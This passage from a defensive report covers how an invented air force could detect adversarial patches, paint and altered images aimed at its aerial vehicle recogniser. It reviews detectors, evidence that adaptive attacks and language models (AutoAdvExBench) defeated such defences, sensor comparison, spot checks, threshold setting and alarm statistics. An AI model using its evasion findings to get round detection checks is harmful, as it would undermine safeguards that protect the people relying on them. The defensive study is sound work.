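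The paper also shows that the verifier depended on being trained on attacks. When the developers removed this training, 99.8% of attacks got past. The developers had used records of normal activity inside the recogniser, called activation signatures, to make the training attacks harder to spot. Detection was slightly better without the signatures, although they helped the verifier to label clean pictures.

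A detector that uses a recogniser's internal features can also stop working when the recogniser is updated. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested detectors against attacks designed to account for them. Detectors moved from one recogniser to another without adjustment had an average AUC of 30%, much worse than guessing. Training a new detector from scratch gave 84%, and adapting the old one gave 88%. However, an adapted detector requires the old recogniser to keep running alongside the new one, and training from scratch worked better when there was very little data from the new recogniser.

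### Looking for the patch itself

A printed patch covers one part of the picture, so software can search for that part. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, list several methods that do this. One, by Tarchoun and colleagues (2023), looks for areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. For a small window that moves across the picture, the entropy is

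H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in the window with value i. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0 bits, and one in which all 256 grey levels are equally common has 8 bits. Optimised patches tend to be very busy, so their entropy is often high. Another method, by Liu and colleagues (2022), trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch.

Computing entropy takes little compute, while running a marking network takes about as much as running another recogniser. Both methods show the analyst where to look. An analyst can check an outlined truck roof in seconds, but an alarm for a whole tile means searching 250,000 pixels for an unknown problem. The outline also makes it possible to cover the patch and run the recogniser again.

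Much of what an aerial camera records is busy too, such as tree canopy, rubble and market stalls. A patch that appears as 12 by 8 pixels gives the software only 96 values to analyse. A window full of black and white stripes has an entropy of only about 1 bit, because it contains just two values in equal shares. An entropy check would therefore tend to miss the crude paint that the air force has most reason to expect.

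Kumar and Agarwal tested a simpler task, deciding whether a picture contains a patch at all. They added ten different patches to photographs from ImageNet and COCO, two large public collections. Detectors tested on the same patch they were trained on were 86% to 100% accurate on COCO, depending on the network and the classifier. An older type of network did best on these familiar patches, but a newer type, the vision transformer, did best on patches that were new to the detector. A buyer who compared products only on known patches could therefore choose one that does worse on new patches.

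They also found that sensor noise makes patches more dangerous. Patches cut one recogniser's accuracy from 76% to 30%, and patches with added noise cut it to between 2% and 3%. The comparison leaves out noise without a patch, so some of the further drop may come from the noise alone. The result is still a reason to test detectors on noisy images, since a cheap camera produces plenty of noise at dusk.

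### How the recent detectors compare

The table separates three kinds of test. The measures differ from row to row, so comparing columns is more useful than comparing rows.

| Attack detector | Attacks seen in training | Unseen attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens (Yang and colleagues) | 97.8–99.85% accuracy | 86–99.6% accuracy | Not tested |
| SAEgis, combined version | 91–100% detection rate | 90–99% detection rate | Not tested |
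| Response profiles (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | 91–99.95% AUC | 90–99.8% AUC | 77–86% AUC |
| Verifier (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | Tested only with adaptive attacks | Tested only with adaptive attacks | 39–47% detection rate with a limit per pixel; 2–62% with a limit on total change |
| GraphRectify (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | Tested only with adaptive attacks | Tested only with adaptive attacks | 88% AUC |

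Unseen attacks reduce these detectors' performance fairly little. However, the new attack types in these papers are usually other ways of making faint digital changes, so they differ from the familiar attacks much less than a physical object such as a tarpaulin would. Attackers who know about the detector reduce its performance much more, and two of the five detectors were not tested against them.

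A simple check sometimes does as well as a complicated one. In the response-profile paper, the confidence check beat the paper's own detector against four of five attacks on one combination of model and image dataset, and took a fifth of the computing time. On another dataset it did far worse, with an AUC as low as 58%.

None of these teams used aerial photographs. Developers tested three of the five detectors mainly on CIFAR-10 and similar collections of small pictures, such as STL-10 and SVHN. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and one of the air force's tiles has about 244 times as many pixels. GraphRectify's developers shrank every test picture to 32 by 32 pixels.

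The object in a benchmark picture fills most of the frame, but a roof patch of 12 by 8 pixels covers only 0.04% of an aerial tile and would hardly change a score computed over the whole tile. Checking only the boxes that the recogniser draws would miss a successfully hidden truck, because it has no box. The air force could cut each tile into 100 small windows and check them all, but with a false alarm rate of 1% per window, 63% of clean tiles would contain at least one alarm if the windows were independent.

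### A long record of broken detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detection methods proposed by other researchers. All ten failed against attacks designed to evade the detector. The same year, Warren He and colleagues defeated feature squeezing, as well as defences that combined several weak detectors, and found that combining detectors added little protection.

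Developers could have avoided some of these failures by attacking their own detectors first. By 2020 many did, but it did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the defences they examined. These came from leading conferences, some were detectors, and their developers had attempted such tests. Developers tend to stop when their own attack fails, while an outsider who wants to break the defence keeps trying.

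Defeating a defence used to take specialists. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models could defeat defences against adversarial inputs without human help. The best system defeated 75% of the defences written as exercises, but only 13% of the real ones, which used researchers' published and often messy code. Those models date from early 2025, and later ones are much better at programming, so the figure for real defences is probably higher now. An air force should not assume that its opponent lacks the expertise to attack a detector whose code is public.

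### Tramèr's argument

Detectors have failed repeatedly, and *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect more failures. It proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε could be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although the classifier would be extremely slow. Researchers have tried for years to build robust classifiers, with limited success, so a claim to have built a robust detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built a robust classifier.

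The proof is short. Treat the recogniser and the attack detector as one system that either gives a label or raises an alarm, and suppose that two things hold for a clean picture x:

1. On x itself, the system gives the right label and no alarm.
2. On every picture within distance ε of x, it gives the right label or an alarm.

Now an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 and submits the result, z. The slow classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of z until it finds one, w, that raises no alarm, and it answers with the system's label for w. The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of z and raises no alarm. The label must also be right, whichever w the search finds, because

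d(w, x) ≤ d(w, z) + d(z, x) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so w falls under the second condition.

Nobody could run this search, because a tile contains 750,000 numbers, and even if each could take only two values there would be 2^750,000 pictures to try. The proof is still useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. If a detector's developers claim that it stops 95% of all attacks of a given size, this implies that a slow classifier could be right on about 95% of pictures under attacks half that size. Tramèr checked the claims for more than a dozen published detectors this way and found that most implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Such a claim could be true, but it is much more likely that the detector was given a weak test.

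The verifier in *Learning to Verify* passes this check. On CIFAR-10, the recogniser was right on about 93% of clean pictures, and 57% of the attacks got past the verifier at its normal settings. The second condition therefore holds for at most 43% of the pictures that the recogniser gets right, or about 40% of all pictures. Researchers have already built ordinary classifiers that do better, so the result is believable but rather modest.

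The classifier in Tramèr's proof is extremely slow, so good detectors may be possible even if good, fast classifiers are not. A developer who relies on this possibility needs very strong evidence. The theorem also applies only to claims about every change up to a certain size, so it does not apply to a team's claim that its detector catches common attacks by people who don't know the detector is there.

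### What a beatable detector is still worth

In most of these tests, the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the detector and unlimited attempts. A real attacker may have copied a published attack, or reused a patch that worked last year, without knowing that a detector exists. The results for unseen attacks are more relevant to that case, and they are quite good. A detector can still be useful even if someone who studies it can easily beat it, as spam filters are.

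A detector can also make attacks harder. When the change to each pixel was limited and attackers with full knowledge also had to evade the verifier, it stopped about half of their otherwise successful attacks. The weaker detectors in the same comparison stopped between 0% and 3%.

The effect might be larger outdoors. A patch already has to survive printing, distance and changing light, which patches in the trials described earlier often failed to do. If it must also look normal to a detector, the opponent has fewer designs to choose from. This argument is plausible, but none of these papers tests it with printed patches.

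Secrecy helps a detector more than it helps a recogniser, at least for a while. The air force can keep the detector at the ground station, so the opponent will not recover it from a crashed drone, and can change it without retraining the recogniser. But the air force should plan for the opponent eventually finding out how the detector works.

The main danger is that an analyst will treat an image as verified because a detector raised no alarm, when this is only weak evidence that the image is clean. Before any check, a tile in the invented example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having been attacked. If a detector that catches 40% of attacks and has a 5% false alarm rate raises no alarm, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,600.

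### What to demand before fielding one

An air force that wants to field an attack detector should ask for at least the following:

- A false alarm rate measured on its own clean tiles, from several seasons, places and cameras. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers need about 3,000 independent clean tiles without a single alarm. The 100 clean pictures in the SAEgis tests could not have excluded a rate of 2%, even with no alarms at all.
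- Detection rates at that false alarm rate. Accuracy on a test set that is half attacked says little about a day on which one tile in a thousand is. AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use.
- Separate results for attacks seen in training, unseen attacks and adaptive attacks. A team that did not build the detector should carry out the adaptive attacks, with full knowledge of it and enough time.
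- More than one kind of limit on the attacker. The verifier's detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 39% to under 3% when the limit changed.
- Proof that the attacks in the test worked. As *Learning to Verify* recommends, testers should confirm that each attack misled the recogniser and stayed within the stated limit, since a detector can look good simply because the attacks were poor.
- Tests with striped paint, tarpaulins, decoys and ordinary cargo markings, photographed from the air. If the detector misses stripes, the air force needs to know that before it relies on it.
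- A comparison with a plain confidence check, to show that the extra computing time buys something.
- A new test after every change to the recogniser, the camera or the preprocessing software. Until someone has done it, the old detector's alarms, and its silence, mean very little.

No detector in the table above comes with all of this evidence. An air force could produce most of what is missing itself in a few weeks, using its own archive and outdoor tests with paint. Adaptive attacks are harder to arrange because they need skilled people whose job is to make the detector fail.

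## Finding an attack across sensors, time and samples

A truck that the recogniser misses in one photograph may still show up on a thermal camera, in the next frame of a video, or if an analyst opens the tile. The single-image scores described above use none of this evidence. An air force can use it by comparing observations that should agree and investigating any that don't.

Noticing the attack is often the slowest part of the response. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and sending out new software takes hours. They call detection time "highly variable" because it depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks.

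### When sensors disagree

Suppose the invented air force adds a thermal camera to its aircraft, so that every tile has a visible and a thermal version, and runs a recogniser on each. Software then compares the two results for each place on the ground. If only the thermal recogniser detects a truck, paint or a patch may have misled the visible-image recogniser, or an intruder may have altered the visible image. If only the visible-image recogniser detects a truck, the object may be a plywood decoy, which has no warm engine.

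Sensors can also disagree for many reasons other than an attack. A truck that has stood overnight with its engine off may look no warmer than the ground. If the two cameras photograph a road ten seconds apart, a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour will have moved about 140 metres. The air force therefore needs to know how often its sensors disagree on an ordinary day.

The comparison misses anything that affects both sensors. Dense trees can hide a truck from both cameras, and a decoy builder can add a heater to fool the thermal camera. An intruder at the ground station may be able to alter both images if they arrive over the same network.

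Zhang and colleagues considered a system that combines cameras, radar and intercepted signals. They expected the use of several sensors to defeat most attacks, because the attacks known at the time worked on only one kind of sensor. A printed patch, for example, would not fool a radar. But they did not test a combined system, and they cite an interview with a DARPA expert for the idea that several sensors could be an effective defence.

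Newer work weakens this argument for some pairs of sensors. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch that, according to its developers, fools recognisers that combine visible and infrared images. A thermal camera is probably still worth having against stripes and plywood, but it protects less well against a skilled opponent than the RAND report implies. Radar measures something quite different from either kind of camera and may resist such attacks better. DARPA's SABER red team could provide better evidence, but *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes plans, not results. The team will have to consider effects on several sensors aboard a drone with visible and thermal cameras and a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (laser ranging).

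The rule for combining the sensors matters too. The simplest is a majority vote, which Zhang and colleagues warn may not be good enough. Suppose three sensors each miss a truck 10% of the time, independently of each other. The vote misses the truck when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If paint makes the visible sensor miss the truck every time, the vote fails whenever either of the other two misses it, which happens in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of cases. Voting also discards evidence, because the one sensor that found the truck is outvoted two to one. An air force that wants to detect attacks should record the sensors' disagreement before taking the vote.

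Sensors may also fail together, even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and two of the three systems failed to identify her correctly. An object that is unusual for one sensor's software can also be unusual for another's, and a majority vote among the sensors would then be wrong.

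A cheaper option is to run several recognisers on the same picture at different resolutions and show a person any picture on which they disagree. Zhang and colleagues recommend this because a patch tends to work only at certain sizes, but they don't report testing it. Broad stripes would probably mislead the recognisers at every resolution.

### When labels flicker or vanish

The Uber car's software also handled changes over time badly. In the 5.6 seconds before the impact, it changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software treated her as a new object and could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later modified the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. US accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

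Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar approach for military systems. The software keeps a list of the objects in the scene and matches each new detection to one of them, regardless of how the detection is labelled. An attack detector can then count how often an object's label changes. A vehicle that goes from "truck" to "building" to no label and back to "truck" within two seconds is worth investigating.

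Combining detections across video frames should catch patches that work only at some heights or angles. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a patch that works in 99% of frames leaves about three detections in ten seconds of video. If all three lie along a road and one truck could have travelled between them in that time, they are decent evidence of a vehicle. However, tracking software that treats isolated detections as noise would discard them.

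An attack that works in every frame leaves no flicker, because the software never makes a first detection to follow. Paint over the whole vehicle is more likely to do this than a patch visible only from above. Trucks that turn or pass under trees will also cause false alarms. With a threshold of 0.50, the label on a truck whose score varies between 0.45 and 0.55 will flicker without an attack, so tracking the scores is better than counting labels.

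The invented air force has no video. But if its successive photographs overlap, the same truck appears in two or three of them from slightly different angles, and the classifier should give the same answer each time. The air force can also compare today's tiles with yesterday's, but trucks come and go, so one that disappears overnight is weak evidence of an attack.

### Testing a whole batch

A statistical test can compare a batch of images with a collection of clean ones, called the reference set. It may detect an attack even when no single image looks suspicious. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe a test of this kind that uses the recogniser's features and measures two differences. The first is a difference in spread:

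VD = (V_X − V_Y)²

V_X measures how widely the features vary within the reference set X, and V_Y measures the same for the batch Y. For the second, the software repeatedly adds faint random noise to each picture and records how its features change. Attacked pictures tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so their features should be less stable.

The software combines the two differences into one number, T, and then has to decide whether T is large enough for an alarm. It mixes the batch with the reference set, splits the mixture at random into two groups of the original sizes and computes the number again. After R such shuffles, it raises an alarm if

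(1 + number of shuffles that gave T or more) / (R + 1) ≤ α

With 99 shuffles and α = 5%, the test raises an alarm when no more than four shuffles reach T. If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD mainly on CIFAR-10. When they attacked every picture in a batch of ten, USAD raised an alarm every time, compared with 29% of the time for an earlier detection test. An adaptive attack lowered USAD's rate to 82% for batches of ten, but it still caught practically every batch of 20 or more. Against a different adaptive attack, USAD caught only 45% of batches of 50, while a detector that examined pictures one by one caught none of the pictures. Pooling pictures therefore seems to help against informed attackers, but the result depends heavily on the attack, and the developers ran these tests themselves.

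A field system will rarely receive a batch made up entirely of attacks. The table shows how often USAD raised an alarm when most of the batch was clean. The tests used a standard attack, a reference set of 100 pictures and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Share of batch attacked | Batch of 100 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 5% | 27% | 37% | 40% |
| 2% | 11% | 9% | 11% |
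| 1% | 9% | 6% | 7% |

When 1% of the pictures are attacked, the test is hardly better than a random alarm, and in the invented air force's case only 0.1% are. Under Zhou and colleagues' approximate rule, halving the attacked share requires about four times as many pictures in both the batch and the reference set, so going from 10% to 0.1% would take 10,000 times as many. USAD detected a 10% attack in 65% of batches of 50. To have the same chance of detecting a 0.1% attack, the air force would need about 500,000 tiles, or ten days of photographs, and a million clean tiles to compare them with.

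Grouping the tiles by location could help a lot. If all 50 attacked tiles lie along one supply road covered by 250 tiles, they make up a fifth of that group, and the test has a good chance of raising an alarm. But splitting the whole day's tiles into groups of 250 means running 200 tests, which at a false alarm rate of 5% gives about ten false alarms a day.

Weather would add more false alarms, because the test responds to any change in the quantities it measures, whether or not an opponent caused it. Zhou and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean pictures of the same kinds of object. The spread measure raised an alarm on 10% of these batches and the noise measure on 8%, instead of the intended 5%, and the first snow would change the pictures far more. With thresholds that allowed alarms on only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, both measures still caught over 99% of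 fully attacked batches. The air force should therefore set its thresholds using clean batches from several seasons. All the attacks in these experiments altered stored pictures, so nobody knows how well the test would detect striped trucks.

### Known test objects

An air force can also test its recogniser by placing known objects in view of its cameras. Suppose the invented air force parks 20 of its own trucks at recorded positions on its side of the front, and the recogniser normally finds 95% of them, or about 19 a day. If the misses are independent, it will find 15 or fewer by chance only about once in 400 days, so a day with 15 is good evidence that something has changed.

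The change could come from anything that affects friendly and enemy trucks alike, such as a dirty lens, snow, a faulty software update, an altered threshold or an intruder who changes every image, and test trucks don't show which. They also can't be used to detect the effect of paint on the opponent's trucks, because they don't have that paint. Tests with them will probably also miss a backdoor, because the trucks don't carry its trigger, and an intruder who alters only selected tiles.

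The air force should move the trucks from time to time, because an opponent who knows where they are can avoid attacking the tiles that show them. It can also feed stored tiles with known answers into the system, which is cheaper and tests the software and the recogniser but not the camera.

### Repeated queries

An opponent who can submit pictures to a recogniser and read its answers can improve an attack step by step. In doing so, he sends many pictures that are almost the same. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, built a monitor that looks for such repetition. It works in three steps:

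1. The software rounds the pixel values, which removes very faint differences between pictures.
2. It reads the picture as one long row of numbers, converts every short stretch of the row into a code that is very hard to reverse, and keeps 50 of the codes as a fingerprint.
3. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier pictures and flags the new picture if it shares more than a set number of codes with one of them.

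Storing fingerprints saves a great deal of time. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one picture directly with a million others.

In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks typically took thousands of queries, and Blacklight detected most of them after two to six. One type took longer to detect, but fewer than 40 queries on average. Rejecting the flagged pictures reduced the attackers' success to zero, even if they continued after the first alarm. The team preferred this to banning accounts, because a determined attacker can open another one.

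Later attacks succeeded much more often. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports success rates of 37% to 100% for adaptive attacks against Blacklight and a similar monitor. It also reports that its developers' own monitor reduced the rate to zero, but this claim deserves the same caution as other developers' tests of their own defences.

Harmless pictures can also resemble each other. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. For this reason, *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises monitors that compare pictures one pair at a time. Looser matching catches more attacks but flags more of these harmless pictures. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, treat this trade-off as fundamental and derive upper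 limits on the detection rate.

Most of this does not apply to the invented air force, because its recogniser takes pictures only from its own aircraft and so receives no enemy queries. An opponent who recovers a copy from a crashed drone can query it on his own computers, where the air force cannot monitor him. A query monitor makes sense if the air force offers the recogniser to allies or other units over a network, because an intruder with a stolen account could then query it. Even then, the monitor would have to allow for video, in which consecutive frames are nearly identical.

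### Spot checks by people

Spot checks work without anyone knowing how the attack was done. A person who opens a tile containing a striped truck will usually see a truck. If the recogniser detected nothing there, the air force has found an error it would otherwise have missed.

Analysts already look at the tiles that the recogniser flags, but spot checks also have to include tiles in which it found nothing. Suppose the recogniser flags 2,000 of 50,000 tiles a day, and the opponent's 50 attacks all hide trucks successfully. All 50 attacked tiles are then among the 48,000 that were not flagged. Checking the flagged tiles more carefully can reveal decoys and wrong labels, but it will never reveal any of these trucks.

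If the opponent has attacked a share p of all tiles, a random sample of n tiles contains at least one attacked tile with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one tile in a thousand is attacked, the chance that a sample of 500 includes at least one attacked tile is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 tiles, or over eight hours of work at ten seconds a tile. An air force that checks 500 tiles a day would reach 95% after six days, provided the attack continued at the same rate.

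Reviewers also miss things, especially after hundreds of empty fields. If a reviewer notices a share r of the attacked tiles he opens, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ

For r = 0.7, a sample of 500 tiles has a 30% chance of revealing an attacked tile. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 4,300 tiles, or nine days of sampling at 500 a day.

Finding attacked tiles can take much less work if analysts start with those on which the sensors disagree. Suppose the visible and thermal recognisers disagree on 1,000 of the day's tiles, including 30 of the 50 attacked ones. About one in 33 of these tiles is attacked, compared with one in 1,000 of all the day's tiles.

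| Sample | Reviewer notices every attacked tile | Reviewer notices 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random tiles | 39% | 30% |
| 100 tiles on which sensors disagree | 95% | 88% |
| Random tiles needed for 95% | about 3,000 | about 4,300 |
| Disagreement tiles needed for 95% | about 100 | about 140 |

Checking 100 tiles takes 17 minutes, but the benefit depends on how rarely the sensors disagree. If they disagreed on 5,000 tiles because the ground was unusually warm, and 30 of those tiles had been attacked, a sample of 100 would have only a 45% chance of containing an attacked tile.

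Checking only the tiles on which the sensors disagree would also be a mistake, because it would miss 20 attacked tiles in this example and every tile in an attack that fools both sensors. With 500 checks, a sensible split might be 100 tiles on which the sensors disagree and 400 chosen at random from the whole day. A perfect reviewer would then have about a 97% chance of finding at least one attacked tile. Only the random tiles give a fair estimate of how many trucks the recogniser misses overall.

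To estimate r, the air force can mix tiles with known trucks into the sample without telling the reviewers which. If the reviewers find 35 of 50 known trucks, r is probably between 56% and 81%. The known trucks should include painted and partly hidden ones, because a reviewer who finds every clean truck on a bare road may do much worse on those. Reviewers should also give their answer before they see the recogniser's, because they may well move on if they see "nothing found" on the screen.

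Some of the missed trucks a reviewer finds will not have been attacked. If 1,000 of the day's tiles contain ordinary trucks and the recogniser misses 5% of them, that adds 50 misses, as many as the opponent caused. The percentages above are the chances of seeing an attacked tile, and recognising the attack is harder. Unless the truck has obvious stripes or a patch, an analyst can only report it as missed, so the air force needs its normal miss rate for comparison.

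### What to record

All these checks depend on records, which the air force has to start keeping before an attack, because it cannot recreate them later. For every tile, including the empty ones, it should keep:

- The raw image from each sensor, before any preprocessing, and the image that the recogniser received. A difference between them that the preprocessing doesn't explain may mean that somebody changed the data on the way.
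- All scores, including those below the threshold, and the threshold in force. A truck that scored 0.48 yesterday and 0.05 today has changed in a way that "nothing found" does not show.
- The versions of the model and the preprocessing software, with their settings. Otherwise a bad update can look like an attack.
- Place and time, along with the aircraft's height, camera angle, sensor and weather. Analysts need these to match tiles between sensors and to compare a snowy day with other snowy days.
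- The tracking history, if there is video, including every change of label.
- Every human check, with the reason for choosing the tile, the reviewer's answer and whether it was a test. If analysts record only the trucks they find, nobody can calculate a miss rate.

The records should also include the positions of test trucks and the make-up of each clean reference set, but these should be stored separately, with tighter access. If outsiders can query the recogniser, the air force also needs to record the account and time of each query.

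Storage is not much of an obstacle. At one byte per number, 50,000 tiles a day of 750,000 numbers each take up 37.5 gigabytes, or about 14 terabytes a year for one copy from one camera. Protecting the records takes more care, because an intruder who can alter images in the data path may also be able to alter the archive. The air force should therefore copy the raw images to a separate system as early as possible, ideally one where nobody can overwrite them.

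## Deciding whether alarms amount to an incident

The invented air force's checks will raise alarms every day, and somebody has to decide which of them matter. Most will be false, even if the attack detector is good.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the air force's attack detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It raises an alarm on 45 of the 50 attacked tiles and on 999 of the 49,950 clean ones. An analyst who opens one of these 1,044 tiles has about a 4% chance of looking at an attack.

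In general, if p is the share of tiles attacked, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

P(attacked | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Clean tiles outnumber attacked ones by about a thousand to one, so the share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false alarm rate f than on the detection rate d. Raising d to 100% would add five true alarms and increase that share from 4.3% to 4.8%, while halving f would increase it to 8.3%.

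Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how the rarity of attacks makes alarms less reliable, using the example of software that looks for intruders on computer networks. He imagined a small site with a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If the software caught every intrusion but also raised an alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, only two thirds of its alarms would be real. People, including specialists, tend to overlook how rare attacks are, which is the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a tool for finding malicious commands. The tool produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, and they worked out only later that the base rate was the reason.

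The air force also doesn't know its base rate, because the opponent decides how many tiles to attack. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends calculating the share of correct alarms for a range of base rates. About 31% of the air force's alarms would be real if the opponent attacked 500 tiles a day, but less than 0.5% would be if it attacked five.

The number of alarms is itself a problem because analysts need time to check them. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), a US Army Research Laboratory paper, uses a figure of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, 1,044 alarms would take 87 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for eleven analysts. If analysts needed only ten seconds per alarm, the work would take less than three hours. Erbacher notes that people often claim analysts can dismiss most false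 alarms quickly, but that nobody validates the claim. The air force should time its own analysts before it decides how many alarms it can handle.

Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore a system whose alarms were usually false, even if they had time to investigate every one. He also mentions security lore that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when guards are used to false alarms. An opponent could get air force staff used to false alarms by putting out harmless but strange-looking objects for a few weeks before the real attack.

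### Where to set the threshold

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The table assumes that the scores of clean and attacked tiles follow two bell curves of equal width, placed to match the 2% and 90% in the example. Real scores will differ, so the air force would have to measure its own.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
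|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 48 | 2,498 | 2% |
| 2% | 90% | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| 1% | 84% | 42 | 500 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 30 | 50 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 35% | 18 | 5 | 78% |

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi aimed for a false alarm rate below 5%. They set the threshold to meet this target rather than to maximise accuracy, because most real inputs are harmless. A 5% rate would still give the air force about 2,500 false alarms a day. The researchers also counted alarms on failed attacks separately from false alarms, since a failed attack can give early warning. The air force should do the same when, for example, a patch triggers an alarm but fails to hide a truck.

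The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a wasted check. Moving from 2% to 1% saves about 500 wasted checks but misses about three more attacks, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 177 wasted checks, or 15 hours of work at Erbacher's rate. Moving from 2% to 5% makes sense if a missed attack does more harm than about 550 wasted checks, or 46 hours of work.

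Missing a hidden missile launcher could easily do more harm than losing 46 hours of an analyst's time, which suggests accepting a false alarm rate of 5% or higher. But the air force would then need about 27 analysts a day just to clear alarms. In practice, the number of available analysts probably limits the threshold more than the cost of their time does.

The air force can use different thresholds in different places. Ho and colleagues point out that checking only high-value decisions raises the base rate of attacks and so makes alarms more reliable. Suppose 2,000 tiles cover the roads that friendly forces will use tomorrow, and 20 of the attacks are on those tiles. At the 2% setting, the tiles produce 18 true alarms and about 40 false ones, so 31% of the alarms are real. The air force could keep the 2% setting for these roads and use 0.1% for the rest of the territory.

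It also needs to keep measuring the false alarm rate, which changes with the images being classified. The analysts' verdicts on each day's alarms show whether the 2% figure is still accurate.

### Grouping alarms by place

Analysts can learn more from where the alarms are than from any single alarm. On a day without attacks, the air force expects 1,000 alarms, with a standard deviation of

√(50,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 31

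The attack raises the expected daily number of alarms to 1,044, an increase of about 1.4 standard deviations. About one clean day in twelve would show an increase at least that large, so the daily total is weak evidence of an attack.

Now suppose the air force divides the territory into 100 sectors of 500 tiles, and all 50 attacked tiles lie in one of them. A clean sector has 10 alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. The attacked sector has about 54, which is 14 standard deviations above that average. Most of its alarms are real, and two analysts could look at all 500 of its tiles, including those without an alarm, in about 42 minutes.

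A simple rule would be to investigate any sector that is three standard deviations above normal, which here means 20 alarms or more. If the counts followed a bell curve, a clean sector would reach that limit only 0.135% of the time. Small counts have a longer upper tail, so the true figure is about 0.3%, and with 100 sectors the air force would get a false warning roughly every three days. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) gives an example from disease surveillance in which the same rule has a false alarm rate of 0.68% instead of 0.135%, and with even smaller counts the rate can reach 9.5%. Raising the air force's limit to 25 alarms should reduce false warnings to one or two a year.

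Sector boundaries can also hide an attack. If the 50 tiles lie along a road that crosses five sectors, each sector has about 19 alarms, just below the limit of 20. Grouping tiles by road as well as by square would help, but each added grouping increases the chance of a false warning.

Epidemiologists use the spatial scan statistic to test whether a cluster of disease cases could be due to chance, and the same test can be applied to alarms. The software moves windows of different sizes across a map and finds the one whose count is least likely to arise by chance. It then simulates many maps without a real cluster and checks how often the most extreme window in each is at least as extreme as the one observed. Because every simulated map goes through the same search, the result accounts for the number of windows tried.

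The air force should merge duplicate alarms before counting them. Erbacher cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 64% of alerts were redundant. If tiles overlap, one odd-looking barn can cause two alarms, and several such barns could look like a cluster.

### Small increases that last

An opponent who attacks only a few tiles a day may never push a sector over its limit. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control. For one sector, the formula is

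Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − K)

Here xₜ is the number of alarms on day t, μ is the expected number, and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum Sₜ starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of quiet days can't mask a later increase. The chart gives a warning when Sₜ exceeds a limit H.

The documentation for SigmaXL, a statistics program, gives half a standard deviation as the typical value of K, which suits detecting a lasting increase of about one standard deviation. SigmaXL's default for H is five standard deviations. For a sector with μ = 10, K is then about 1.6 and H is about 16.

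Suppose that from day 2 the opponent attacks five tiles a day in the sector, which raises the expected number of alarms to 14.4.

| Day | Alarms | Calculation | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 11.6, below zero | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 + 13 − 11.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.4 + 15 − 11.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.8 + 12 − 11.6 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 5.2 + 16 − 11.6 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 14 | 9.6 + 14 − 11.6 | 12.0 |
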